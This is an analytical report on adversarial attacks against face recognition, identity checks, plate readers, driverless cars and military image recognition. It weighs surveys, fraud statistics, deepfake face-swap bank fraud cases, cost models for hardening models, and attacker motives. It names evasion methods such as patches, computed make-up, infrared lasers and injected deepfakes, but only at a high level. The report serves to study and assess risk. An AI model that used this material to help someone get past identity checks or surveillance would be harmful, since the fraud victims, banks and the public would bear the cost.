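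The researchers distinguished third parties, meaning anyone at all, from company insiders, a group in which they included clients. A bank that offers its face check only to registered customers might therefore report no third-party access, although a fraudster can register. The access figures are probably too low for such systems.

### How much of this applies to cameras

Grosse and colleagues do not report access separately for vision systems, and their sample probably contained few. About 9 per cent of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and not all of those would work with cameras. Input size is better evidence, because more than half of the respondents described inputs of 10 to 1,000 numbers, and even a small colour picture of a face has tens of thousands. Most of the systems therefore did not work directly on photographs, and the 4.1 and 34.6 per cent should not be read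 as rates for face recognition or object detection.

The access questions did not distinguish sending a file to a model from appearing in front of its camera. An engineer who runs a plate reader can truthfully answer that no third party may submit data to the model, although every passing driver shows it a plate. Passers-by usually do not see the model's output, so they cannot use attacks that learn from queries and are left with transfer attacks or trial and error. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer attacks for a similar reason, since 7.4 per cent of respondents in their survey let outsiders submit inputs but did not show them the outputs.

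For the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), commissioned by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), interviewers telephoned 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. A quarter already used "computer vision, image processing and generation". That category includes programs that create pictures as well as recognition software, so the share that runs detectors or face checks must be smaller. Of the companies in that category, 60 per cent had bought the software ready-made or from an outside supplier.

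When interviewers asked which security features AI companies should build into their products, 39 per cent of all businesses expected nothing specific and 33 per cent were unsure. Of the businesses already using AI, 47 per cent had no security practices specifically for it. Companies that had or planned such practices most often named firewalls, which would not stop someone from wearing patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system, and 29 per cent could not describe their practices.

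Only 3 per cent of the businesses called took part in the survey, or 16 per cent of those that gave a definite response, though many of the rest didn't use AI. Large and medium-sized companies were over-represented and DSIT did not correct for this, so it warns against treating the results as representative.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a newer official survey, used a representative sample but covered AI in less detail. It found that 31 per cent of British businesses were using, adopting or considering AI in late 2025. Of these, 24 per cent had practices to manage AI's security risks, or about 7 per cent of all businesses. In the 2024 survey, 40 per cent of AI users had such practices, but this does not show a decline, because the newer figure includes companies only considering AI and the older sample contained more large firms.

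Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a conference in 2023. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Of the eight with experience of neural networks, five chose poisoning as the best description of an attack and two chose altered inputs. Respondents with a security background worried more about such attacks. The sample is too small to establish that link, but the 2022 survey of 139 practitioners also found more concern among those who knew about attacks on machine learning. Low concern in a company may therefore mean that nobody there has studied the subject.

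In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work on securing frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The top ten included deterring states from stealing AI systems, protecting model weights and controlling AI agents, but nothing specific to cameras or face recognition. Because the question was about frontier AI, that omission is weak evidence that vision systems need less protection. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The researchers disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked for its influence.

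Surveys from the biometrics industry are closer to the subject, but they mostly measure opinion. The Biometrics Institute is a membership body for organisations that use or supply biometrics. Its *Keeping It Real* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of the experts it surveyed saw deepfakes as a significant threat, while 91 per cent were confident in biometrics as a way to secure digital identities. That confidence may be sincere, but people who work in biometrics have a stake in it. The institute gives the full results only to its members.

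Surveys that promote products often use categories too broad to help here. HSToday's *98% of Organizations Desire Biometric Orchestration as AI-Driven Fraud Surges* reports that nearly half of respondents had experienced AI-driven fraud in the past year. That figure combines deepfakes, invented identities and injection attacks, so it cannot show how many attackers fooled a face recognition model. Sellers of "orchestration", or software that coordinates several biometric products, would welcome the headline finding of demand for it.

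Other widely cited statistics concern attacks on people. The vendor iProov cites a Gartner study in which 37 per cent of cybersecurity leaders had encountered deepfakes during video calls, and a Ponemon Institute finding that 41 per cent of organisations had seen deepfake attacks aimed at executives. The attacker in such a scam has to convince a colleague, and recognition software may not be involved.

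### Why surveys cannot count attacks

Staff can report only the attacks that someone noticed, so their answers about attacks are less reliable than their answers about things they can look up, such as a query limit, the origin of a model or who is responsible for defending it. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 respondents whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Only five of the 24 described attacks on machine learning, three by evasion and two by poisoning. Four described other security problems, such as stolen computing power, six described data breaches, and nine gave no usable details.

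Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. The respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The survey therefore contains no clear report of a deliberate attack on a vision system, though one could be among the nine reports without details.

Five in 139 is 3.6 per cent, but the true share could be far higher. If 36 per cent of respondents had had their systems attacked, a fifth of those had noticed, and half of those who noticed had been willing to report it, the survey would still show 3.6 per cent. The true share could also be lower, since the vehicle errors may not have been attacks. Respondents who reported circumventions worked in organisations with more defences, but this doesn't settle what the true share is, because an attack may prompt a company to prepare, or a company with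 better monitoring may notice more attacks.

The respondents are also not a random sample. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts, online communities and direct messages, and some who declined felt they knew too little or that the subject did not concern them. Grosse and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the 2024 survey, but this assumes a random sample, so it does not cover the bias from who chose to reply.

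Companies also have reasons to keep silent. After internal risk assessments, two large multinationals refused to let Bieringer and colleagues interview their staff, so the study covers only smaller firms. Even for ordinary cyber attacks, DSIT found that only 40 per cent of affected British businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the business.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by collecting individual cases. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) gathered 32 AI security incidents of all kinds from earlier and new reports. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found that companies still lacked practical standards for reporting such incidents, although laws will soon require reports. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better incident sharing as the second most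 important task in the field. Reporting rules may lead companies to disclose more of the attacks they know about.

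## Records of harm: who loses money, service or reputation

Records of stolen money are better than records of attacks, because someone eventually has to account for the loss. But banks and police usually classify losses by what the thief did with an account rather than by how the thief got past an identity check.

### Fraud totals and what they leave out

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had used generative AI to make false identity documents, photographs and videos. Some had used these to open accounts and launder money from other crimes, such as loan fraud and online scams. FinCEN treats deepfakes that deceive a customer or employee as a separate problem. It doesn't give the number of cases or the total loss for either kind.

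FinCEN asked banks to mark later reports with a code so it could count them. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports but not the number with that code. Even that number would be incomplete, because banks often find a false document only when they review a customer's application again, and they may never do that for an account that doesn't arouse suspicion.

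The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints from victims in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams, in which scammers use AI-written messages or fake celebrity videos to persuade people to hand over money, accounted for $632 million of the losses. Identity theft, the category closest to defeating a face check, accounted for 460 complaints and $1.6 million, or 0.2 per cent of the losses.

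That small figure is weak evidence that false faces cost little. A victim of identity theft may see the debt but not the video used to open the account, and so have no reason to mention AI in a complaint. Identity theft of all kinds cost complainants $186 million, but it is unclear from the complaints how much of that involved a face check.

British banks publish more detailed categories. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts payment fraud at £1.28 billion in 2025. A face check could have been one of the obstacles in three of its categories:

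| Type of fraud | Losses | Cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card account opened in someone else's name | £16.1m | 21,141 | £762 |
| Card account taken over | £37.8m | 82,030 | £461 |
| Theft through a mobile banking app | £43.9m | 25,180 | £1,743 |

Together these come to £97.8 million, or about 8 per cent of the total. Many of the thieves probably never had to pass a face check, since stolen passwords can be enough to enter a banking app. But UK Finance counts only cases with a loss, so the table leaves out accounts that impostors open just to receive stolen money. The harm from defeated face checks could therefore be more or less than £97.8 million. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, mention "selfie injections" in a foreword to the same publication but give no figure.

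Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that nearly 800 British organisations sharing a database recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Cifas names AI-enabled impersonation as a growing concern but does not count it separately. Unauthorised SIM swaps, in which a thief takes over a victim's phone number to receive their security codes, rose by 402 per cent. Cifas does not give the number of swaps, so the rise may be from a small base, but it suggests that some thieves find it easier to intercept security codes sent by text than to fool face recognition.

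Vendors publish figures on attacks against face checks. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts and reports a 40 per cent rise in injection attacks. These figures count attempts, and a blocked attempt may cost a bank almost nothing. Entrust also sells identity checks, so it benefits if customers worry about such attacks.

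### Losses traced to defeated checks in Hong Kong

Individual police cases come closer to isolating the harm. In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had allegedly used at least 21 lost identity cards to apply for 44 bank accounts. Thirty applications passed the banks' online checks. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1066* (2025), the group took HK$860,000 (about $110,000) in loans and card purchases, or about $3,700 per successful application, and laundered more than HK$1.2 million.

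According to a police statement collected by the AI Incident Database, the group used AI to merge a scammer's face with the cardholder's in half of the successful applications. In the other half, they replaced the photograph on the card with the scammer's own. The face comparison was correct in those cases, as it was with the Californian in wigs, but the document check failed. The statement does not give the number of attempts with each method, so it is unclear whether the two worked equally well.

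The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* describes a much larger case, in which police arrested 22 people on suspicion of using similar merged photographs from September 2024 and laundering more than HK$190 million ($24.4 million). The two cases may overlap, so adding their figures could double-count. The amount laundered is also a poor measure of the losses caused by defeating a face check, because much of it may come from other crimes whose victims are already counted in the fraud statistics.

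In an earlier case, reported in The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*, a group used identity cards stolen from at least eight people, and face-swapping software for the face checks, to open 54 bank accounts and submit up to 90 loan applications. Lenders approved only four loans, worth HK$200,000 (about $26,000) in total. They may have refused the others because they also look at income and credit history, so an impostor may be able to open many accounts but borrow little.

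The best-known Hong Kong deepfake case involved a much larger loss. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) describes an employee who received video calls from someone posing as senior officers of the company. The company lost about $26 million in 15 transfers, a thousand times as much as the lenders lost in the earlier case. The deepfake deceived a person, and no face check was involved. If the two cases were combined in a total for "deepfake fraud", almost all of it would be a loss that better face recognition could not have prevented.

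### Who repays the money

In Britain, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the account holder approved the payment. If a thief gets past a face check and moves the money, the payment is unauthorised. UK Finance reports that banks refund almost all cases of unauthorised card fraud. If an impostor opens a new account and borrows on it, the lender has paid the impostor, and the person impersonated has to dispute the debt. Taxpayers bear the loss when the face check protects a public benefit, as in California.

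In authorised push payment fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, small businesses and charities for such losses up to £85,000, though they may deduct an excess of £100. The rule covers only payments within the United Kingdom. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that no other country requires such reimbursement.

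The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that victims got back £316 million in the rule's first 18 months, or 88 per cent of the money it covered. Firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for customer carelessness. On UK Finance's wider measure, which also counts payments abroad and by larger businesses, victims recovered 61 per cent of their losses in 2025.

Defeating a face check can contribute to these losses even though it deceives no account holder. Scammers need accounts to receive the money, and FinCEN found that criminals had opened some for this purpose with AI-made identities. If an impostor opens an account at one bank and a victim at another bank pays £10,000 into it for a fake investment, the loss counts as an investment scam in the statistics. Yet the scammers might have had nowhere to receive the money if the first bank's identity check had worked.

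In the United States, FinCEN runs a programme through which it asks foreign partners to freeze stolen money. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the programme. The partners froze $182.2 million, and victims got back $95.5 million, or 26 per cent of the amount reported. Of the frozen money, $21.1 million came from account takeovers, again with no indication of how the thieves got in.

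### Rejected customers and stopped cars

Fraud statistics record stolen money but leave out most of the cost of preventing theft. A bank that tightens its face check after an attack will send more honest customers for manual checks. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a card, and a stricter setting refers 2,000 more honest applicants for a manual check at £10 each. If the setting also stops five more impostors, the bank pays £4,000 for each impostor stopped. The average loss in UK Finance's figures for such cards is £762, so the change would not be worthwhile unless the bank also feared fines or money laundering.

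FinCEN's advice could have a similar effect on honest customers. It lists repeated technical glitches during a live check, or a request to switch to another means of communication, as possible signs of a deepfake. A customer with an old phone and a poor connection could have the glitches and make the request. The official totals do not include the cost of extra checks, or of suspending a service or rushing out an update after an attack. A company may know these costs, but outsiders can rarely estimate them.

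In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable a driverless taxi with a traffic cone (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). When the activists placed the cone on the bonnet, the car switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of such incidents over a few months.

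The cone was a real object on the bonnet, and stopping is a sensible response to one. The car did not have to misperceive anything, so the cone is not an adversarial example. The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* reports that any relatively large object would work, so the cone's shape and colour were not essential. Waymo and Cruise did not explain why their cars stopped. The cone may also have blocked a sensor, which is a different attack from misleading the model that interprets the sensor's data.

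The activists therefore achieved system-level success without needing model-level success. They exploited the caution that designers build into such cars. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR, in a story KQED republished, that software may make a car as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. His study of open-source driving software found that ordinary roadside objects could cause abrupt stops. A less cautious car would be harder to stop with a cone but more likely to keep driving when it should stop.

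Each cone stopped only one car, so the effect on the whole service was limited. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 at night. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles took far more cars off the road when it made Cruise halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The city's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations. Ordinary errors and a regulator's response to a crash probably disrupted these companies' service more than the protesters did.

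### Lost customers and unnamed manufacturers

Safe Street Rebel wanted to damage the companies' reputation more than disrupt their service. An organiser told NPR that the group hoped the funny image of a disabled car would captivate people. The California Public Utilities Commission still voted 3–1 that summer to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

Flock, which makes license plate readers, has suffered clearer damage, but its opponents, on both the left and the right, object mainly to surveillance. OPB describes police officers who used plate readers to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office that tracked a woman who may have had an abortion. In August 2026 Flock shortened its recommended data storage period and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system.

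The 100 or more cities that have switched off plate readers or cancelled contracts are a small part of the market. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, so even if all of those cities were Flock customers, it would have lost roughly 2 per cent of its agencies. The cancellations also cannot be used to measure the effect of Swearingen's wrapped car, because he showed it only in August 2026, when the dispute over surveillance was already under way.

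Opponents have also sawn down, painted over, driven into and shot at Flock cameras, with damage in at least 36 states, according to an NPR review of local news. A sawn-down camera records nobody until someone replaces it, whereas a patterned car keeps at most its own entry out of the police log. A protester in Minnesota blocks a camera for a few minutes at a time by holding a sign in front of it with a roof rake. None of these methods uses a crafted input, but Flock or its customers still bear the cost.

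Reputational harm from adversarial attacks is much harder to measure when researchers do not name the affected products. Wang and colleagues did not link their results to named cars, so nobody can compare a manufacturer's sales or share price before and after the disclosure. Manufacturers can defend a request for anonymity on security grounds, because attackers could use a named result to target a car before its maker has fixed it. Naming cars would also embarrass only the companies whose cars the researchers chose, while untested rivals with the same weakness would look safe.

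Manufacturers may also worry about lawsuits, since someone injured in a later crash could use a published test to argue that the company knew of the weakness. But leaving the company unnamed keeps the information from drivers and removes a commercial reason to fix the fault. Researchers could agree to withhold the name for a fixed period, which would give the company time to release an update.

### Impersonated people and misread plates

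UK Finance acknowledges that victims of impersonation still face administrative work and an emotional toll after a bank has repaid their money. The eight Hong Kong suspects made about two applications for each lost card, so one victim might have to dispute accounts at more than one bank. Cifas reports that most victims of identity fraud are over 60, but cases among people aged 21 to 30 grew fastest, by 32 per cent. When an impostor invents a person, no real person has to deal with a stolen identity, but the bank and the victims of any scam that uses the account still lose money.

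Drivers can suffer more immediate harm when a camera misreads a plate. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after incorrect matches. OPB cites a 2024 analysis by a California police department in which Flock had misread the plate in 71 per cent of the alerts it sent. The cameras may misread a much smaller share of all plates. For example, if a camera reads 100,000 plates, correctly reads all ten that police want and misreads 25 others as wanted plates, 25 of its 35 alerts, or 71 per cent, are wrong.

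These were ordinary errors, but an attacker who could control the misreading could choose the victim. If somebody secretly altered another person's plate so that cameras read it as a stolen car's, the police might stop that person with guns drawn. Comparing the photograph with the wanted number should expose the error, but past stops suggest that officers sometimes skip this check or make it too late.

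### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to protect high-risk AI systems against attacks, including crafted inputs known as adversarial examples. It calls for appropriate measures but sets no maximum success rate for attackers.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards.

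The law may also not cover the face checks that thieves are known to have defeated. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a suspect, but excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, which would normally include a bank's selfie check. The bank still has a financial reason to protect the check, but Article 15 would probably not require its supplier to do so.

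Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It plainly covers hacking into a car's computer, but it is less clear whether it covers a sticker on a road sign, because the attacker never touches the car or its software.

An injured person could also sue. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove negligence. The manufacturer remains liable even if a third party, such as the person who put up the sticker, contributed to the accident. A court would have to decide how much resistance to attack the public is entitled to expect, and it might judge a car that misreads a strip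 of tape more harshly than one that fails against a pattern computed over several weeks. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so a bank that lends money to an impostor would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

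## Risk models: likely attackers and threat levels by application

A company that may have to pay when somebody fools its model has to decide how much to spend on protection. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies should, for now, spend their money on something other than robust models, which are trained to withstand adversarial examples. They report that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and that the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with. A bank would lose money from those extra mistakes every day, even if nobody attacked it.

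### When a hardened model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues treat risk as the chance of an attack multiplied by its cost, and ask when a hardened model costs less overall than an ordinary one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost to hardening. An ordinary error costs c and a successful attack costs rc, so r = 100 means that an attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Against the hardened model, their equations let attacks succeed only as often as the model makes ordinary errors. The average cost per input is then

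ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + rcp

hardened model: c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rcp(1 − A + z)

The two costs are equal when

rp(A − z) = (1 − p)z

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer work, and the right side is the cost of extra errors on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy at which hardening still breaks even:

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

Suppose that the ordinary model is right 95 per cent of the time and that one input in 100 is an attack.

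| Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error (r) | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 48 points |

The last row seems unrealistic. A face check that was wrong more than half the time would drive customers away, so each ordinary error would soon cost more than c.

Hardening also has a fixed cost D, which the company spreads over the N inputs that the model handles before its replacement. If r = 1, hardening pays only when each error costs at least

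c = D / (N(Ap − z))

Take D = $1 million, N = 10 million, p = 0.001 and no loss of accuracy. There are 10,000 attacks, the hardened model stops 9,500 of them, and each must cost at least $105 to justify the expense. If hardening loses a twentieth of a percentage point of accuracy, the figure rises to $222. If it loses a tenth of a point, the denominator turns negative and hardening never pays, however expensive the errors are. (The paper's printed equation for this step subtracts the cost of attacks on the hardened model where it should add it, but the result that Raff and colleagues draw from it is the correct one.)

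The acceptable loss of accuracy depends heavily on whether p counts all impostors or only those who use adversarial examples, the only attacks that hardening stops. If a bank pays £10 to check an honest applicant by hand and loses £762 to each impostor, the average British loss on a card account opened in someone else's name, r is about 76. If one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor and p counts them all, the bank could apparently give up 6.7 points of accuracy for a hardened model. But the impostors in court records injected deepfakes or forged documents. If one impostor in 100 uses an adversarial example, p falls to one in 100,000 and the acceptable loss to 0.07 points.

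Assuming that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds also favours hardening. Raff and colleagues themselves cite tests in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time. If a third of attacks succeed, the 0.95 points in the table's top row fall to 0.28.

### Which attacks they consider realistic

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by type and by what the attacker knows. The verdicts are their own judgements about an average company.

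| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means companies can already buy or build an effective defence without hardening the model. The grid's two realistic entries cover almost everything an outsider might try against a camera or face check, so the grid is less reassuring about these systems than the paper's title is.

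Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical because an intruder who can copy a company's model can usually do more harm in simpler ways. That reasoning fails when attackers can get the model without breaking in. Phones, cars and door terminals may all store their models on the device, and anyone can download an open-source plate reader. Raff and colleagues make this exception for antivirus software, which criminals can buy and take apart, and it applies equally to a second-hand car.

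They then examine eight published cases, including the AdvHat sticker and the Shanghai tax fraud. They doubt the hat would achieve its purpose, because it works much less well on other face models and draws attention to a wearer who wants to avoid it. An operator could also crop out the sticker or vary the match threshold. Their argument is persuasive where a guard is watching, but there may be nobody to notice the sticker at an unattended camera.

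They blame the tax fraud on the decision to rely on face recognition at all, and recommend fingerprints or, better, a cryptographic key that the office issues in person. A hardened model would not have helped, since the face comparison was correct. Fingerprints might not have helped much either if the fraudsters could tamper with the phone that read them. The key is a stronger defence, but every business would have to visit an office once, and remote checks exist to avoid that inconvenience.

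### Cheaper defences and how far they go

Raff and colleagues prefer to defend against evasion with safeguards around the model. A service can require a second factor or a registered payment card before it makes a prediction, return only "match" or "no match", watch for unusual customer behaviour, and retrain the model every few months so that an existing attack stops working. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* after assessing a widely deployed product. They criticise researchers for studying models in isolation from the software around them.

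A second authentication factor protects existing accounts better than new ones. Retraining a model helps against an adversarial pattern that exploits that model's quirks, but a pattern that already works on several models may also work on the retrained version.

Random audits are the most useful of their proposals because they let a company measure p rather than guess it. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attack, the company can be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in 1,000. At r = 1, it can then reject any hardened model that loses more than 0.095 points of accuracy. The bank with r = 76 would need to audit about 300,000 inputs to show that p is below one in 100,000.

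The reviewers must also be able to recognise an attack. They would notice patterned glasses but probably not faint noise. Auditing a detector's output cannot reveal a successful hiding attack, because the detector draws no box around the hidden person or object. To find these attacks, the operator has to sample raw video.

Raff and colleagues name three kinds of organisation that should work on robust models now: governments, which face hostile states; banks and other financial institutions; and suppliers whose models many customers build on. They advise other organisations to wait. The three exceptions cover border gates, police cameras, military systems, remote account opening and the big face comparison services, so the advice to wait applies mainly to organisations such as offices with a face reader on the door.

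### What the average leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but fraudsters choose their targets. If a bank tightens its checks, they may move to a competitor. The bank may then measure a low p and wrongly conclude that it never needed the tighter checks.

An average also treats a million losses of $100 and a single loss of $100 million as equal. A bank can budget for the small losses, but a carmaker has more reason to worry about the rare large one, especially because a pattern that fools one car may fool every car with the same software. Carmakers also can't add a second authentication factor to road signs, and the closest substitutes are a stored map and extra sensors.

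Raff and colleagues accept that their advice will become outdated. As companies close the easier routes, adversarial attacks will eventually take the least effort, so they argue that long-term plans should include robustness. Adversarial attacks may soon be the easiest way to defeat identity checks. *ARMOR++* (2026) uses AI agents to attack deepfake detectors, with one model interpreting the picture and another choosing and adjusting the methods of attack. Fraudsters could use such a tool to get face swaps past a bank's checks.

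### Types of attacker

An attacker does a similar sum. Let q be the chance that an attempt works, G the gain from a success, k the chance of being caught on each attempt, F the cost of being caught, C the cost of developing the attack, and n the number of attempts. The expected profit is

n(qG − kF) − C

and the attacker compares it with the profit from the best alternative. A fraudster who practises on a phone at home can live with q = 5 per cent, since that means one success in 20 tries on average and a failure may cost nothing. For a traveller at a border gate, the same 5 per cent is hopeless if each failure brings an officer over.

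Fraudsters repeat an attack for as long as it earns money, so they care about cost and volume. Insiders have better access than other attackers, but their actions are logged under their names. People who object to surveillance usually have small budgets and want to stay within the law. A garment that works half the time may be enough for them, but not for a fugitive, who can go to prison after a single detection.

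Saboteurs and activists want disruption or publicity, so almost any malfunction is enough for them. States can pay for months of development and may capture an opponent's equipment. Researchers and hobbyists have produced nearly all the known attacks that use computed patterns. They gain from publishing rather than from the harm, but anyone can use what they publish.

### Grading the applications

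The next table names the likeliest attacker for each application and what that person could do instead of computing a pattern.

| Application | Likeliest attacker | Access | Payoff | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | Thief, or someone close to the owner | The phone itself, for a few tries | Messages, banking apps | Watching the owner type the passcode |
| Remote account opening | Fraudster | The app at home, often with several tries | Loans, accounts for laundering | Injected deepfake, forged document |
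| Border gate | Traveller using a false identity | One try, near staff | Entry under another name | A lookalike's passport, a blended passport photograph |
| Police watchlist | Wanted person | Walking past, without seeing the result | Staying unrecognised | Cap and mask, another route |
| Driver assistance | Vandal | The roadside | Little or none | Removing or counterfeiting a sign |
| Robotaxi | Activist | The roadside and the car's body | Publicity, disruption | Traffic cone |
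| Plate reader | Driver avoiding tracking | Own car, without seeing the result | Gaps in the log | Stolen plate, broken camera |
| Military image recognition | Opposing army | Own vehicles, captured drones | Vehicles and crews that survive | Netting, decoys |

The evidence for computed patterns falls into four grades: seen in use, shown on products, shown on models only, and conjectured. No application has evidence in the first grade. The chance of use is a judgement based on the evidence, what the attacker would gain and the alternatives. "Low" means that the attacker would nearly always do better with something simpler. "Moderate" means that a computed pattern offers a real advantage but remains unreliable. "High" means that a capable attacker has a strong reason to develop one now.

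| Application | Evidence for computed patterns | Chance of use | Harm from one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | Models only | Low | One person's money and privacy |
| Remote account opening | Products | Moderate | Typically hundreds or thousands of pounds |
| Border gate | Conjectured | Low | Slight or severe, depending on the traveller |
| Police watchlist | Products | Moderate | A missed suspect or a stranger stopped |
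| Driver assistance | Products | Low | Usually none, at worst deaths |
| Robotaxi | Models only | Low | A blocked street, at worst deaths |
| Plate reader | Products | Moderate | A missing entry or a stranger stopped |
| Military image recognition | Models only | High | A lost target or a strike on the wrong one |

"Products" can mean a single component. Researchers have fooled a commercial face comparison service and, with low success rates, commercial liveness checks, but nobody has published a computed pattern that got a bank account application through the whole process. Remote account opening still rates "moderate" because fraudsters can practise cheaply and sell what they gain. They have little reason to use computed patterns, however, because face swaps work well enough.

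Phone unlocking is much harder to attack, though it looks similar. A thief gets a few tries before the phone requires its passcode, and many phones also measure depth or use infrared light. The painted volunteers whose phones stopped recognising them had achieved dodging, which doesn't help a thief who needs to be recognised as the owner.

Border gates seem safe mainly because officers stand nearby and would notice patterned glasses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) weaken that argument in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, which describes an attack using an infrared laser, whose light people cannot see. They report that it also worked on commercial face recognition models they knew only partly or not at all. A gate could filter out infrared unless its liveness check depends on that light. Most impostors would still do better to borrow a lookalike's passport, since resemblance alone made false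 matches much more common in the Homeland Security tests. An intelligence service might take more trouble to get one of its own officers through, but an average threat level would hide such a rare case.

A wanted person has a better reason to use a computed pattern on a city street. Make-up attracts less attention than a mask, and computed make-up did well at evading recognition in a mock surveillance system. The threat rating is no higher than "moderate" because the wearer cannot tell whether the make-up is working, and one recognition may be enough for an arrest.

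Driver assistance has the strongest evidence of a weakness in actual products, but attackers perhaps have the least motive to exploit it, because someone who wants to cause a crash can simply remove a stop sign. People are less likely to report a crafted pattern than a missing sign, and such a pattern might appeal to a patient saboteur or to someone targeting a particular car model. Robotaxis attract more hostility, but activists who wanted to stop them were able to do so with a traffic cone.

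### Military image recognition

Armies expect deception and can spend heavily on it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested whether printed patches could hide a Jeep from a drone. They had full knowledge of the three detectors they attacked. In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they misled the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against aircraft at military distances.

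Lack of knowledge was a smaller obstacle in the digital tests. An attacker with full knowledge cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither the design nor the training data still cut it to 18 per cent. However, the attacker altered whole images, and such noise transfers between models far better than patterns an army could paint on a truck.

Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would let the detector find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a clever program to follow it. That depends on how many detections the program needs. If frames were independent, a tracker that requires three detections in a row would take more than nine hours on average to get them.

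They conclude that attacks that hide objects threaten the US military less than the research literature implies, because ordinary concealment is cheaper and systems that combine several kinds of sensor are harder to fool. They tested one such concealment method on a radar model by simulating small metal reflectors on vehicles. The model's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent, but recovered to 56 after retraining. They left decoys for later work, although the road tests suggest that making a false object appear is often easier than hiding a real one.

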